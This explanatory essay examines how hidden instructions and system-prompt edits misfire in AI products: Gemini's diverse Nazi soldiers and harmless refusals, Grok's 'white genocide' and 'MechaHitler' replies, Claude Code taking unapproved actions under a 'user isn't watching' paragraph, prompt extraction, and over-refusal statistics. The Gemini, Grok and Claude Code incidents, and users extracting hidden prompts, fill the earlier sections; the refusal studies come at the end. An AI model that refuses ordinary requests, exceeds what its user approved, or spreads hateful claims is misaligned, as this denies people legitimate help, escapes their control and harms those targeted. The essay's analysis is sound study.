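Users showed that Gemini's image feature, which Google withdrew in February 2024, drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. It also refused harmless requests. Google's Prabhakar Raghavan blamed the soldiers on tuning meant to show a range of people. He said the refusals happened because the model had, over time, become far more cautious than Google intended and treated some very ordinary prompts as sensitive.

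Raghavan's post clearly describes the intended scope. Someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, may well want to see a range of people, but someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for. Giving the model that explanation would have supplied most of the missing exceptions.

Google's post doesn't explain how the instruction reached the model. "Tuning" could mean fine-tuning, but OpenAI's DALL-E 3 card uses the same word for editing a system prompt. Users also circulated what they said were hidden instructions, extracted from Gemini, for rewriting image requests. The post doesn't mention them. Either rewriting or a trained guideline could have produced the pictures that users saw, so Gemini is weaker evidence about rewriting than DALL-E 3.

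Meta had the same problem as Google. Baum and Villasenor note that its image generator, Imagine, drew similar criticism for racially diverse pictures of the US Founding Fathers.

### The cost to historical accuracy

The incidents show that diversity instructions can produce false pictures, but not how often. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens with 756 test cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each case named a historical event and a group of people who took part in it. GPT-4o proposed the events and used Wikipedia passages to label who was involved. Two people checked 130 of the labels and judged about 93% of those correct.

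The researchers asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion, an open image model, to draw the participants, with and without one of two phrases calling for diversity. One phrase was "from diverse racial groups", and the other said that anyone could have the role regardless of skin colour or race. A classifier then assigned each face to one of seven racial groups, and the researchers compared the groups in each picture with those in the historical record. A picture also got credit for every group it correctly left out, so a score of 65% can still mean a poor match with the record.

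DALL-E 3 scored 64.9% on race without either phrase, 56.6% with the first, and 56.4% with the second. Stable Diffusion's score fell less, from 63.7% to 58.6% with the first phrase and 60.8% with the second. In about 35% of the race cases, DALL-E 3's pictures became both more diverse and less accurate.

Even without an added phrase, DALL-E 3's pictures contained on average about 1.3 more racial groups than the record supported. The phrases raised this to 2.0 and 2.2. OpenAI's own rewriting may explain some of the 1.3, because the researchers used the standard programming interface, where developers had seen DALL-E 3's prompts rewritten. If so, the study measured the effect of a second diversity instruction added to a hidden one, and the full effect of diversity instructions could be larger than these drops.

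Wan and colleagues also tried three fixes for DALL-E 3. In the simplest, a language model reasoned step by step about the request before DALL-E 3 drew the image. In the other two, the language model first gathered facts about who had taken part, either from its own memory or from Wikipedia, and added them to the prompt. The table shows how accurate the images were on race with each fix.

| Prompt given to DALL-E 3 | "From diverse racial groups" | "Irrespective of skin colour or race" |
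|---|---|---|
| Diversity phrase alone | 56.6% | 56.4% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 64.8% | 62.9% |
| With facts from the model's memory | 66.1% | 60.9% |
| With facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 69.5% |

Reasoning recovered most of the lost accuracy on race but much less on gender. The paper describes how a model could work out that only men had taken part in an event and then, because the prompt still asked for diversity, plan ways to change that fact.

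Wikipedia facts worked best, raising accuracy above the level reached when no diversity phrase was used. Part of that advantage may come from the study's design, because the researchers used the same retrieval process to label the correct answers. Every request in the race tests also concerned a historical event, whereas a product would have to recognise which requests need such facts and still show a range of people to someone who asks for a picture of a doctor.

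### Recognising when a difference matters

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) tested that kind of recognition directly. It treats Gemini's images of racially diverse Nazis as one example of models' wider failure to distinguish prejudice from legitimate differences between groups. Its other examples include Gemini suggesting Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China. The experiments used text models, so they are evidence about the rewriter's judgement but not about the image model.

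The researchers wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer treats two groups differently in half of each set and the same in the other half. For instance, a clothing shop bans headwear, and the model must choose which item the shop could forbid an interviewee to wear. Under American law on religious accommodation, the right answer is the baseball cap, not the hijab. Four of the sets concern facts like this one, and the other four depend on values, such as whether one insult does more harm than another.

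Two scores summarise the results. Difference awareness is the share of questions in the first half that the model answers correctly. Contextual awareness is A / (A + F), where A is the number of distinctions the model draws correctly in the first half and F is the number it draws in the second half, where it should draw none. A model that answered every question in the first half correctly but also drew a distinction in every question in the second would score 1 on difference awareness and only 0.5 on contextual awareness. Random guessing gives one third on both.

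Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024 on both established fairness tests and new ones. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o did best on the established tests, scoring between 0.95 and 1, but seldom scored above 0.75 on the new ones. Of the 37 existing fairness benchmarks the researchers reviewed, 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences.

Four instructions to be unbiased, taken from earlier research, lowered difference awareness in nearly every case on three of the larger models, including on questions of fact. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither sex was. Instructions that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness, so the models also drew distinctions where they shouldn't.

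The researchers concluded that no single prompt is likely to enable a model to recognize when different treatment is appropriate. An instruction such as "show a range of people" can make a model more or less inclined to vary people's appearance, but it doesn't help the model recognize which requests call for variety. Encouragingly, contextual awareness improved with general ability, but difference awareness didn't, and the researchers suspect that it depends more on how companies train their models to behave.

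They suggest different remedies for different kinds of question. Retrieving documents could help with questions of fact, much as it did for Wan and colleagues. Questions of value need more human guidance about when to distinguish between groups. When a request leaves the matter open, a product can offer several versions, as Google Translate does when a Turkish sentence about a doctor could mean "he" or "she". An image product could likewise return several pictures.

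### Taking the instruction away

A company could avoid these misfires by deleting the diversity instruction, but the original bias would probably return. Baum and Villasenor's tests offer indirect evidence of this. When they asked DALL-E 3 for "a successful person", the rewriter added an office tower and a tailored suit but nothing about ethnicity, gender or age. All 20 pictures showed someone who appeared to be white, male and young, details the image model had added itself.

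Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, compared the output of three open image models, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, with and without a language model rewriting the prompts. Rewriting significantly reduced bias and increased variety. But when the prompt was elaborate and the user had already made most of the choices, the pictures sometimes departed from what the user wanted.

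Deleting a hidden instruction can also reduce bias. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) studied open image models in which a language model interprets the request and passes on an internal representation of it instead of a rewritten sentence. The default system prompts in these products tell the language model how to interpret and expand requests, and removing them reduced the bias. When the researchers decoded the internal representations of neutral requests such as "a botanist", they often found gendered words that the user hadn't written. These words were much rarer without the system prompt.

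The two findings are compatible. DALL-E 3's diversity rule counteracted the image model's defaults, so removing it exposed them. The instructions that Park and colleagues removed had encouraged the language model to fill in missing details, which it did with stereotypes. To learn what a line in a hidden prompt does, a company has to remove it and measure the difference.

Park and colleagues also propose a replacement, FairPro, in which the language model writes a new instruction for each request. The model looks for stereotypes the request might trigger, keeps whatever the user specified, and varies the rest. Given "a female data engineer", it keeps the gender and varies age, ethnicity and appearance. FairPro reduced bias, and pictures matched their prompts almost as well as before. It increased computing time by 5% for one model and 23% for another.

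FairPro's rule would prevent misfires in which an added instruction overrides the user's words, but it might not prevent those involving historical subjects. A request for the Founding Fathers doesn't mention race, so the rule allows race to vary even though the Founding Fathers were white. The benchmark consisted of requests about occupations, which don't test this problem.

### Image products since 2025

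In March 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT an image generator built into GPT-4o. Lambert (2025), in *GPT-4o's images and lessons from native input-output multimodality*, argues that behaviour is far easier to control with a single model. When the older product drew elephants for users who had asked for none, it was hard to tell whether the rewriter or the image model had caused the error. A single model can also draw on the user's original words and everything it has learned about the subject as it produces the picture.

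OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares GPT-4o's image generator with DALL-E 3. For requests such as "a doctor", the share of pictures showing a white person fell from 90% to 67%, and the share showing a man fell from 86% to 79%. For requests whose subjects have a known appearance, such as "the founding fathers", the people in the pictures matched expectations 97% of the time, up from 92%.

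The new generator was therefore more varied where users had left the choice open and more accurate where historical facts determined it. Wan and colleagues had found that diversity phrases made images more varied but less accurate, but these figures suggest that a product can improve both. The reason for the improvement is unclear, since the whole design had changed and the addendum doesn't specify which rewriting rules DALL-E 3 was using in the comparison. OpenAI planned to address the remaining bias through further training with more diverse examples. It also chose to follow users' explicit requests for historically inaccurate pictures.

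OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that reasons about a request and can search the web before drawing. This resembles the repair that worked best for Wan and colleagues, and it could supply the facts that a short hidden instruction leaves out. But OpenAI's published tests of the model cover violence, sexual content and other policy violations, and include no results on demographic variety or historical accuracy. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, for the next version, has no such results either. No comparable public figures show whether the gains of 2025 have lasted.

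Image products were still rewriting users' requests in 2026. In March and April of that year, Urman and colleagues collected rewritten prompts from Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and compared them with prompts they had collected from DALL-E 3 a year earlier. They used 280 everyday scenes, such as "a living room", and varied each across 31 combinations of language and place. Users typically couldn't turn the rewriting off, and only developers could see the rewritten prompts.

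The rewriters added national clichés to scenes that had little to do with them. They added snow and birch trees to prompts set in Finland, even when the subject was advertising or politics, and pyramids and hieroglyphs to prompts set in Egypt. For the Swiss and Nordic settings, 77% to 96% of the prompts contained at least one of the ten most distinctive added words.

To test whether the rewriting caused the clichés in the pictures, the researchers gave the original prompts and GPT-Image-1.5's rewritten versions to two open image models with no rewriting step. The prompts covered Australia, Britain, India and the United States. Only the rewritten prompts made kangaroos a distinctive feature of the Australian pictures, and pubs and cobblestones distinctive features of the British ones. India was a partial exception, because the original prompts also produced some stereotypes, such as bindis.

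As in the earlier misfires, the rewriter adds these clichés whether or not the scene calls for them. The audit didn't examine the hidden instructions, so it doesn't show whether they asked for local colour or the rewriter added it because of its training. Outsiders can distinguish what the rewriter added from what the image model added only while companies let them see the rewritten text. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI's image generator, but xAI had withdrawn access to its rewritten prompts.

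## System-prompt changes in chat and coding products

A system prompt comes before every conversation in a product, so a line added for one topic can just as easily affect answers about an unrelated one, such as baseball. The best-documented cases involve Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Both companies published explanations of what went wrong, but xAI's left out a lot.

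### An unauthorised edit to Grok

People on the social network X can ask Grok a question by tagging it in a post. On May 14, 2025, someone edited the prompt used for these replies. In a statement included in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI called the edit unauthorised and said it directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company didn't publish the edit's wording or name the person responsible.

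Landymore reports in *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* that the chatbot gave Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor, what it called its instructions. The text directed Grok to treat the debunked conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa as real and to reflect this in its responses "even if the query is unrelated". Tufekci pointed out that Grok might have made the text up.

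Because the true wording is unknown, the editor's purpose is also uncertain. If the recited text is genuine, its author wanted the subject to appear in unrelated replies, and Grok followed the instruction. If the real edit only covered questions about South Africa, the unrelated replies were a misfire. xAI's description is consistent with both possibilities.

For several hours, Grok brought up South Africa in replies about Medicaid cuts, a picture of a dog and HBO Max's name change. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes a reply that gave a baseball player's statistics and then discussed attacks on white farmers. Other replies never answered the user. When users complained, Grok apologised and went straight back to the subject, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

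The instruction may have reached Grok indirectly. *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Can't Stop Talking About White Genocide* (The New Republic, 2025) reports that when a user asked about a way to clear the sinuses, Grok answered that the question seemed "unrelated to the provided analysis on white genocide in South Africa". Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, had noticed other replies mentioning a "Post Analysis". He suspected that a second, hidden model had received the instruction and was writing an analysis for Grok to read along with each post. xAI blamed the bot's prompt but didn't explain how the product put that prompt together, so Fraser could be right.

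Either way, a line or two of text is enough to cause this behaviour. The News Minute's *Grok's 'white genocide' responses show how generative AI can be weaponized*, an article by computer scientists who study AI misuse, reports that independent researchers got similar replies by adding a short instruction of this kind before their prompts.

On May 15, Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, on the grounds that "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that xAI attributed this reply to the same unauthorised change. The Decoder suggests that Grok, which had reportedly been instructed to be sceptical of mainstream narratives, may have applied that instruction to a subject that whoever edited the prompt hadn't considered. If that is right, the Holocaust reply is a better example of a misfire than the replies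 about South Africa.

Aric Toler, a reporter at the New York Times, first documented the problem, and other news outlets confirmed the pattern. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. By then, two computer scientists had pointed to the system prompt, because editing it is the quickest way to change a bot's output if you don't care about the effect on everything else.

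xAI restored the earlier prompt. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The review rule addressed a real weakness. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, recounts that in February an employee had added a line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and that xAI removed it after users noticed. But a rule about who may edit a prompt doesn't stop an authorised person from writing a line that is too broad.

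### Old instructions return to Grok

In July 2025, instructions that xAI had already retired caused trouble with Grok. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the three that xAI identified. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

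xAI didn't explain what its staff had originally wanted from these lines, but they suit a bot that joins public conversations. A joke deserves a light reply, and few people enjoy reading a stiff paragraph under a post about football. None of the three makes an exception for a hateful post. xAI hadn't meant to use them at all by July. It called them "deprecated", a programmer's word for something that remains in the code but that people should no longer use. An update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 accidentally made them active again.

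The instructions stayed active for 16 hours. Czopek describes a thread that began when a troll account with a Jewish surname insulted children who had died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas. Grok replied with an antisemitic meme about surnames. When a user asked which historical figure would best deal with the problem, Grok named Adolf Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI, the instruction to follow a post's tone and context led Grok to prioritize matching earlier posts in a thread, even when it should have refused. The instructions also reinforced whatever leanings users had already shown, including hate speech.

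The tone instruction is a clear case of an over-inclusive rule. Its author presumably wanted replies that fit the conversation, and matching the tone achieves that in most threads, but in a hateful thread it produces hateful replies.

xAI noticed the replies on the morning of July 8 and used ablation to find the cause. This means removing one part of the prompt at a time, running the system again and seeing whether the bad behaviour stops. Outsiders had been looking at a different line. The published prompt told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and Willison's best guess was that this line and a neighbouring one were to blame. xAI then named three lines that had never appeared in its published prompts, as Willison notes in *54 posts tagged "system-prompts"*. The promise it had made in May therefore hadn't given the public the text that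 mattered. Willison wanted xAI to publish each prompt automatically whenever it went into use, instead of relying on someone to copy it across.

xAI's statement doesn't give the results of its ablations. It's impossible to tell from outside how much each line contributed, or whether the published line about political incorrectness made the others worse.

xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system and published a new prompt. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes the revised text, which still encouraged politically incorrect claims but required empirical evidence for them and ruled out anecdotes. It also told Grok to treat the opinions of X users as biased, and allowed it to ignore a user who demanded a partisan answer in a fixed format. Most of these changes add a condition that the earlier text lacked.

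### Whether a prompt alone could do this

Two days after the chatbot expressed admiration for Hitler, and before xAI published its findings, Willison quoted the programmer Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame a prompt update. Bicking argued that tweaking a system prompt can't push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. Willison added that even if the prompt did unlock the behaviour, that would point to a looser approach to safety at xAI.

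Training, the obvious alternative explanation, wouldn't account for why Grok changed so abruptly after one update. Grok was trained partly on posts from X, and Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* considers whether those posts had become more hateful as the site moderated them less. That might have made the model worse over months.

The two explanations are compatible. xAI's dates and ablations are good evidence that the prompt set off the behaviour on July 7, but not that it would have had the same effect on another model. A model with stronger training against hate speech might match the tone of an angry football fan and still refuse to match a Nazi's. Musk made a similar point at the time when he said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which is a complaint about the model. A fair test would give the same three lines and the same threads to models from several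 companies, but xAI reported no such comparison. It blamed the prompt and not the underlying model, and a company has some reason to prefer that explanation because a prompt is much easier to fix.

Bicking's objection has less force against the May incident, because a model needs no special defect to raise an irrelevant subject when its instructions tell it to. Grok's training does seem to have limited the damage. In one reply that Czopek quotes, Grok brought up "white genocide" in answer to a question about a pitcher's pay, but called the claim highly debated and added that South African courts had described it as "imagined". The prompt seems to have determined the subject of that reply, but not everything Grok wrote about it.

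A company's own prompt history can be a poor guide to what controls its model. xAI removed the February line about Musk and Trump. The Decoder reports that in tests that April, Grok still avoided its earlier criticism of the two men, although, according to xAI, the prompt remained unchanged. The Decoder suspected that xAI was also using other methods, such as fine-tuning.

### Grok 4 looks up its owner's opinions

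Days after the July incident, users found that the new Grok 4 sometimes behaved as if it were following a hidden instruction, though it probably wasn't. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its reasoning log showed that it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel". In another user's test, it searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine".

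Willison got Grok to repeat its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. The prompt told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. Willison guessed that Grok searched for Musk's views when asked for its own because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. The response changed a great deal when Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported. Grok then ran several searches and produced a long comparison with a table. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that Grok also didn't look up Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango.

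xAI confirmed most of this on July 15. Grok 4 reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. A question about its surname had caused a related problem. Grok has no surname, so it searched the web, found a viral meme and answered "MechaHitler".

xAI added a line to the prompt for each fault. Under the first, Grok's responses had to come from its "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. If a user asked about "such preferences", Grok was to give its own reasoned view. Under the second, if a question concerned Grok's own identity, behaviour or preferences, Grok was to distrust outside sources and avoid searching. xAI later added the words "even when asked".

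Both lines cover more than the complaints that prompted them. "Such preferences" could mean Grok's preferences or Musk's. If it means Musk's, someone who asks what Musk has said about immigration should get Grok's opinion on immigration. Taken literally, the other line would stop Grok from searching when a user asks how newspapers covered its behaviour in July, a question it can't answer well without searching. Willison doesn't report either mistake, and a capable model would probably work out what xAI meant, but those questions would be the best ones to try first when testing the two lines. According to The Decoder, xAI also said it intended to change the model itself to correct its habit of consulting Musk, which would make the first line unnecessary.

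### Word limits in Claude Code

In Claude Code, the model writes a little text, makes a tool call such as reading a file or running a test, reads the result and continues. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the full history.

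Anthropic wrote the line because its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, was wordy, and long answers cost more and take longer to read. The company was also addressing the problem through training and changes to how the product displays the model's thinking. It knew there was a trade-off, because the extra text made Opus 4.7 smarter on hard problems.

Anthropic found that the line, in combination with other changes to the prompt, had hurt the quality of the code Claude Code wrote. By removing lines to measure the effect of each, it found a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. That is a modest loss on a single test, and the product's overall performance did not necessarily fall by the same amount.

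The post doesn't explain how a limit on explanations made the code worse. One plausible explanation is that the model's notes stay in its context window, so what it writes about one file can help it with the next, and the limit shortened those notes. Twenty-five words between tool calls are plenty to correct a typo but may be too few for a bug that involves a dozen files. The prompt allowed longer final responses for tasks that needed more detail, but it made no such exception for text between tool calls.

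Anthropic added the line in preparation for Opus 4.7, but it also went into the prompts for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Users had been complaining about Claude Code since early March, which made the prompt's effect harder to isolate. Two earlier changes had also caused problems, and each of the three changes affected different users at different times.

| Change to Claude Code | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
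|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after an idle hour | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The word limits can't have caused any complaint from before April 16, and together the complaints looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

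Anthropic had tested the line for several weeks before release, and its evaluations showed no regression. It found the drop only when it investigated the complaints with a broader set of evaluations. Even a relevant test can miss an effect of this size. Suppose a test contains 500 programming tasks, and a new line lowers the share the model solves from 70% to 67%. If the company runs the test once with each prompt, the standard error of the difference is about √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or 2.9 percentage points, so chance could easily hide the drop. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance threshold, the company would need roughly 3,800 tasks for each prompt, or fewer if it compared the results task by task.

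Anthropic removed the line on April 20, four days after adding it, and announced new controls. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to remove lines one by one to learn what each does. It built tools that make prompt changes easier to review. Under new guidance, its developers must restrict a change meant for one model to that model. Any change that might make the model less capable gets a longer trial period and a gradual release. More of Anthropic's staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code, because many had been using versions with features still being tested.

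These measures address most of what went wrong. Testing each model separately would have shown the effect on Opus 4.6, and a gradual release would have exposed fewer people to it. Line-by-line ablation is less certain to catch a line that does harm only alongside others. For a prompt with 100 lines, removing each line once takes 100 tests, but removing every possible pair takes 4,950. Anthropic found that the word limits acted in combination with other changes, which suggests that such pairs matter.

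InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes one dissatisfied user who thought it deceptive to publish benchmark results and then change the system prompt without telling anyone. Another said that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic had supposedly removed them, and wrote a script to counteract them before each edit. InfoQ treats the script's success as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the support is weak because the script targeted five problems at once. The user also complained about the phrase "short and concise" rather than the numerical limits, so Anthropic could have removed the limits and left an older request for brevity in place.

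### An instruction that assumes nobody is watching

The word limits were at least based on a true observation about Opus 4.7. *Proceed Without Asking* (Milco, July 2026) describes a paragraph in Claude Code's system prompt that began with a false statement about the user. The paragraph told the model that it was operating autonomously and that the user wasn't watching and couldn't answer questions during the task. The model should therefore take any reversible action that followed from the original request, and stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope.

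This is sensible for some work. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide for developers, recommends a nearly identical paragraph "for autonomous pipelines", in which software starts the model and no user is present. The guide explains that, deep into a long session, the model occasionally stops to ask for permission it doesn't need. In an unattended pipeline, the work then waits until someone arrives to answer.

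Milco was at the keyboard, with the tool set to require manual approval. Over about a week, the tool had repeatedly taken directions Milco hadn't approved and made serious errors by reading too much into requests. The paragraph is a likely cause but may not be the only one. Anthropic's guide warns that Fable 5 sometimes takes unrequested actions, such as drafting an email, and Milco doesn't report testing the tool without the paragraph.

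Milco found the text by asking the model why it was behaving this way. A model's description of its own instructions is poor evidence, as the Grok case showed, and on Milco's work account the model replied that there was no such paragraph. Milco then searched the installed Claude Code program file and found the wording in two places. The product seems to add the paragraph for only some users. Milco guessed that Anthropic was either leaving it out for business accounts or running an experiment.

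The paragraph states as a fact that the user can't answer questions. A model that treats that as true has no reason to look for an exception, however good its judgement, because the instruction would be right if the statement were true. "If the user can't answer questions, proceed without asking" would apply only when it should, provided that the model could detect whether anyone was there. Ordinary software is better placed than the model to decide whether the instruction applies. Claude Code can already detect whether the user has chosen to approve actions by hand, and could leave the paragraph out when they have.

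To fix this, Milco added a contrary rule to the file of standing instructions that Claude Code loads in every session. The rule states that the user is watching and can answer at any moment, and it requires the model to refer every technical decision with more than one defensible answer to the user. This suits the way Milco works, but the statement that the user is watching will be false if Milco ever leaves the tool running overnight.

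### Why Anthropic shortened the prompt

By July 2026, Anthropic had decided that much of Claude Code's system prompt did more harm than good. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), by Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic's technical staff, reports that the company removed over 80% of the prompt for its most advanced models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

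The main reason was that the prompt constrained the model too tightly. An earlier version told it to write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. (Comments are notes to human readers, which the computer ignores.) Anthropic knew this was wrong for some requests. A user might prefer fuller comments, and very complicated code might need several lines of explanation. But older models often wrote incorrect comments without this rule, so the company accepted some bad results to avoid a larger number of worse ones. Schauer describes much the same trade-off for people who follow rules. In this case, the trade-off stopped being worthwhile when the models' judgement improved.

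Under the new instruction, the model should write code that reads like the code around it, with a similar density of comments. This replaces a fixed limit with a standard that the model can check against the file it is working on. The instruction helps less in an empty project, where there is no surrounding code to imitate.

Conflict between instructions was another reason. When Anthropic's staff read records of their own sessions, they found single requests containing contradictory instructions from different sources, one to leave documentation as appropriate and another not to add comments. The model could usually infer what the user wanted, but it had to work through the contradiction first. Shihipar told Willison that prohibitions cause particular trouble because Claude tends strongly to obey them, even when they conflict with the user's later requests.

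Anthropic moved detailed guidance on code review and on checking finished work from the system prompt into separate files, which the model opens when a task calls for them. Instructions for using a tool now appear only in that tool's description, whereas the old prompt had often repeated them. The company also removed many examples after finding that newer models followed them too closely.

Rewriting a broad instruction is harder than deleting one. Cat Wu told Willison that the team had replaced a rule to always verify interface changes with a request to run the app after "larger changes". Wu immediately saw a problem with the new wording too, because it doesn't define a large change, and small changes may also need testing. Wu advised asking how a well-intentioned person might misread an instruction, and softening it until it is true every time the model receives it.

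OpenAI gives similar advice for GPT-5.6. Willison quotes its finding that, in a sample of internal coding tests, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut the number of tokens by 41–66%. The advice concerns repeated instructions, examples and wordy tool descriptions, so the gain may come as much from removing clutter as from removing overly broad rules.

Anthropic's claim of no measurable loss depends on what its evaluations measure. The word limits had also passed weeks of testing in April. The company has since widened its tests, but Wu said the team still isn't fully confident that a change to the prompt improves the product. Its first evaluations checked whether the model fixes the bug and passes the tests. The team is still adding evaluations for habits that annoy people, such as stopping after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether to continue.

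## What a system prompt does to requests it was not written for

The complaints about Grok and Claude Code came from people who noticed a problem, but a line in a system prompt can also change many answers that nobody complains about. To find those changes, researchers send the same requests under different system prompts and count the differences in the answers. Most of this work concerns instructions about caution, because refusals are easy to count and sets of harmful and harmless requests already exist.

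### Refusing more and refusing better

When a company adds a line about safety to its system prompt and its model refuses more harmful requests, the model may have become better at recognising them or readier to refuse anything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) use signal detection theory to distinguish these possibilities in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. Discriminability is how well a model's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and response bias is the model's general readiness to refuse.

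Both come from two numbers. H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless ones.

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Discriminability, d', is zero if the model refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often. A lower response bias, c, means the model refuses more readily.

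One way to picture refusals is to give every request a score for how dangerous it looks. The scores of harmless and harmful requests form two overlapping bell curves, and the model refuses anything above a cut-off. The distance between the two peaks is called d', and the position of the cut-off is called c. Lowering the cut-off always makes the model refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones.

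Suppose an assistant refuses 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Its d' is 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.93. The company then adds an instruction to be cautious, and the assistant refuses 97% of harmful requests. If d' hasn't changed, z(F) is now 1.881 − 2.927 = −1.046, so the assistant refuses about 15% of harmless requests.

Harmless requests are usually far more common than harmful ones, so most of the added refusals are of harmless requests. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, adding the line makes the assistant refuse 7 more harmful requests and about 970 more harmless ones. Those 970 refusals are misfires, because the company wrote the line for harmful requests. A company that tested the line only on harmful requests would see the refusal rate rise from 90% to 97% but would miss the misfires.

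### Seventy-two prompts and thirteen models

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing, asking clarifying questions or relying on evidence. Each family had three levels of clarity, with three wordings of each. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, received the same 850 requests (600 harmful and 250 harmless) under every prompt. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30 of the requests because of the cost. A smaller language model classified each response without seeing the system prompt behind it.

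Each figure in the table is the share of the variation in a score that one factor explained after the researchers accounted for the other factors, so the figures don't add up to 1.

| Factor | Discriminability (d') | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity of the prompt | 0.014 | 0.188 |

Prompts that prioritised refusal gave the lowest average c, 0.302, and prompts that prioritised answering gave the highest, 0.553. All 13 models shifted in that direction. At the study's average d' of about 2.37, a model would refuse roughly 81% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones under the refusal prompts, compared with 74% and 4% under the answering prompts. The caution line in the invented example lowered c by 0.60, a much larger change.

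Prompt families had some effect on discriminability (d'). For example, prompts to answer directly gave a d' of 2.46, against 2.25 for prompts to rely on evidence. But most of these differences were not statistically significant, and their direction varied between models. Differences between models were much larger. Among the ten tested on all 850 requests, d' ranged from 0.98 for a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to 3.02 for Gemma 4 31B. A company that wants fewer errors of both kinds will probably gain more by changing the model than by rewording the prompt.

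These scores count only outright refusals. A clarifying question or a safe alternative in response to a harmful request is scored as a failure to refuse, even though it may be a good response. Such responses were common, and clarifying questions alone made up 47% of responses under the prompts that encouraged them. Because d' measures only how a model uses refusals, a model with a low d' may still detect harm well.

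The evidence on the newest models is also thin. The comparison of all 13 models on the same requests used only 28 requests, eight of them harmful. Prompt family still affected bias more than discriminability in that comparison, but the individual scores of the three proprietary models are not very reliable.

### Whether explicit wording or a fallback helps

The vaguest prompts in the study only named a priority, as in "Be safety-first when responding." Explicit prompts also said when the priority applied, and the most detailed ones added what to do in unclear cases. Average c fell from 0.506 to 0.435 to 0.363 as the prompts became more detailed, while d' barely changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). These averages imply that refusals rose from about 75% to 80% of harmful requests, and from 4.6% to 5.8% of harmless ones, between the vaguest and most detailed prompts.

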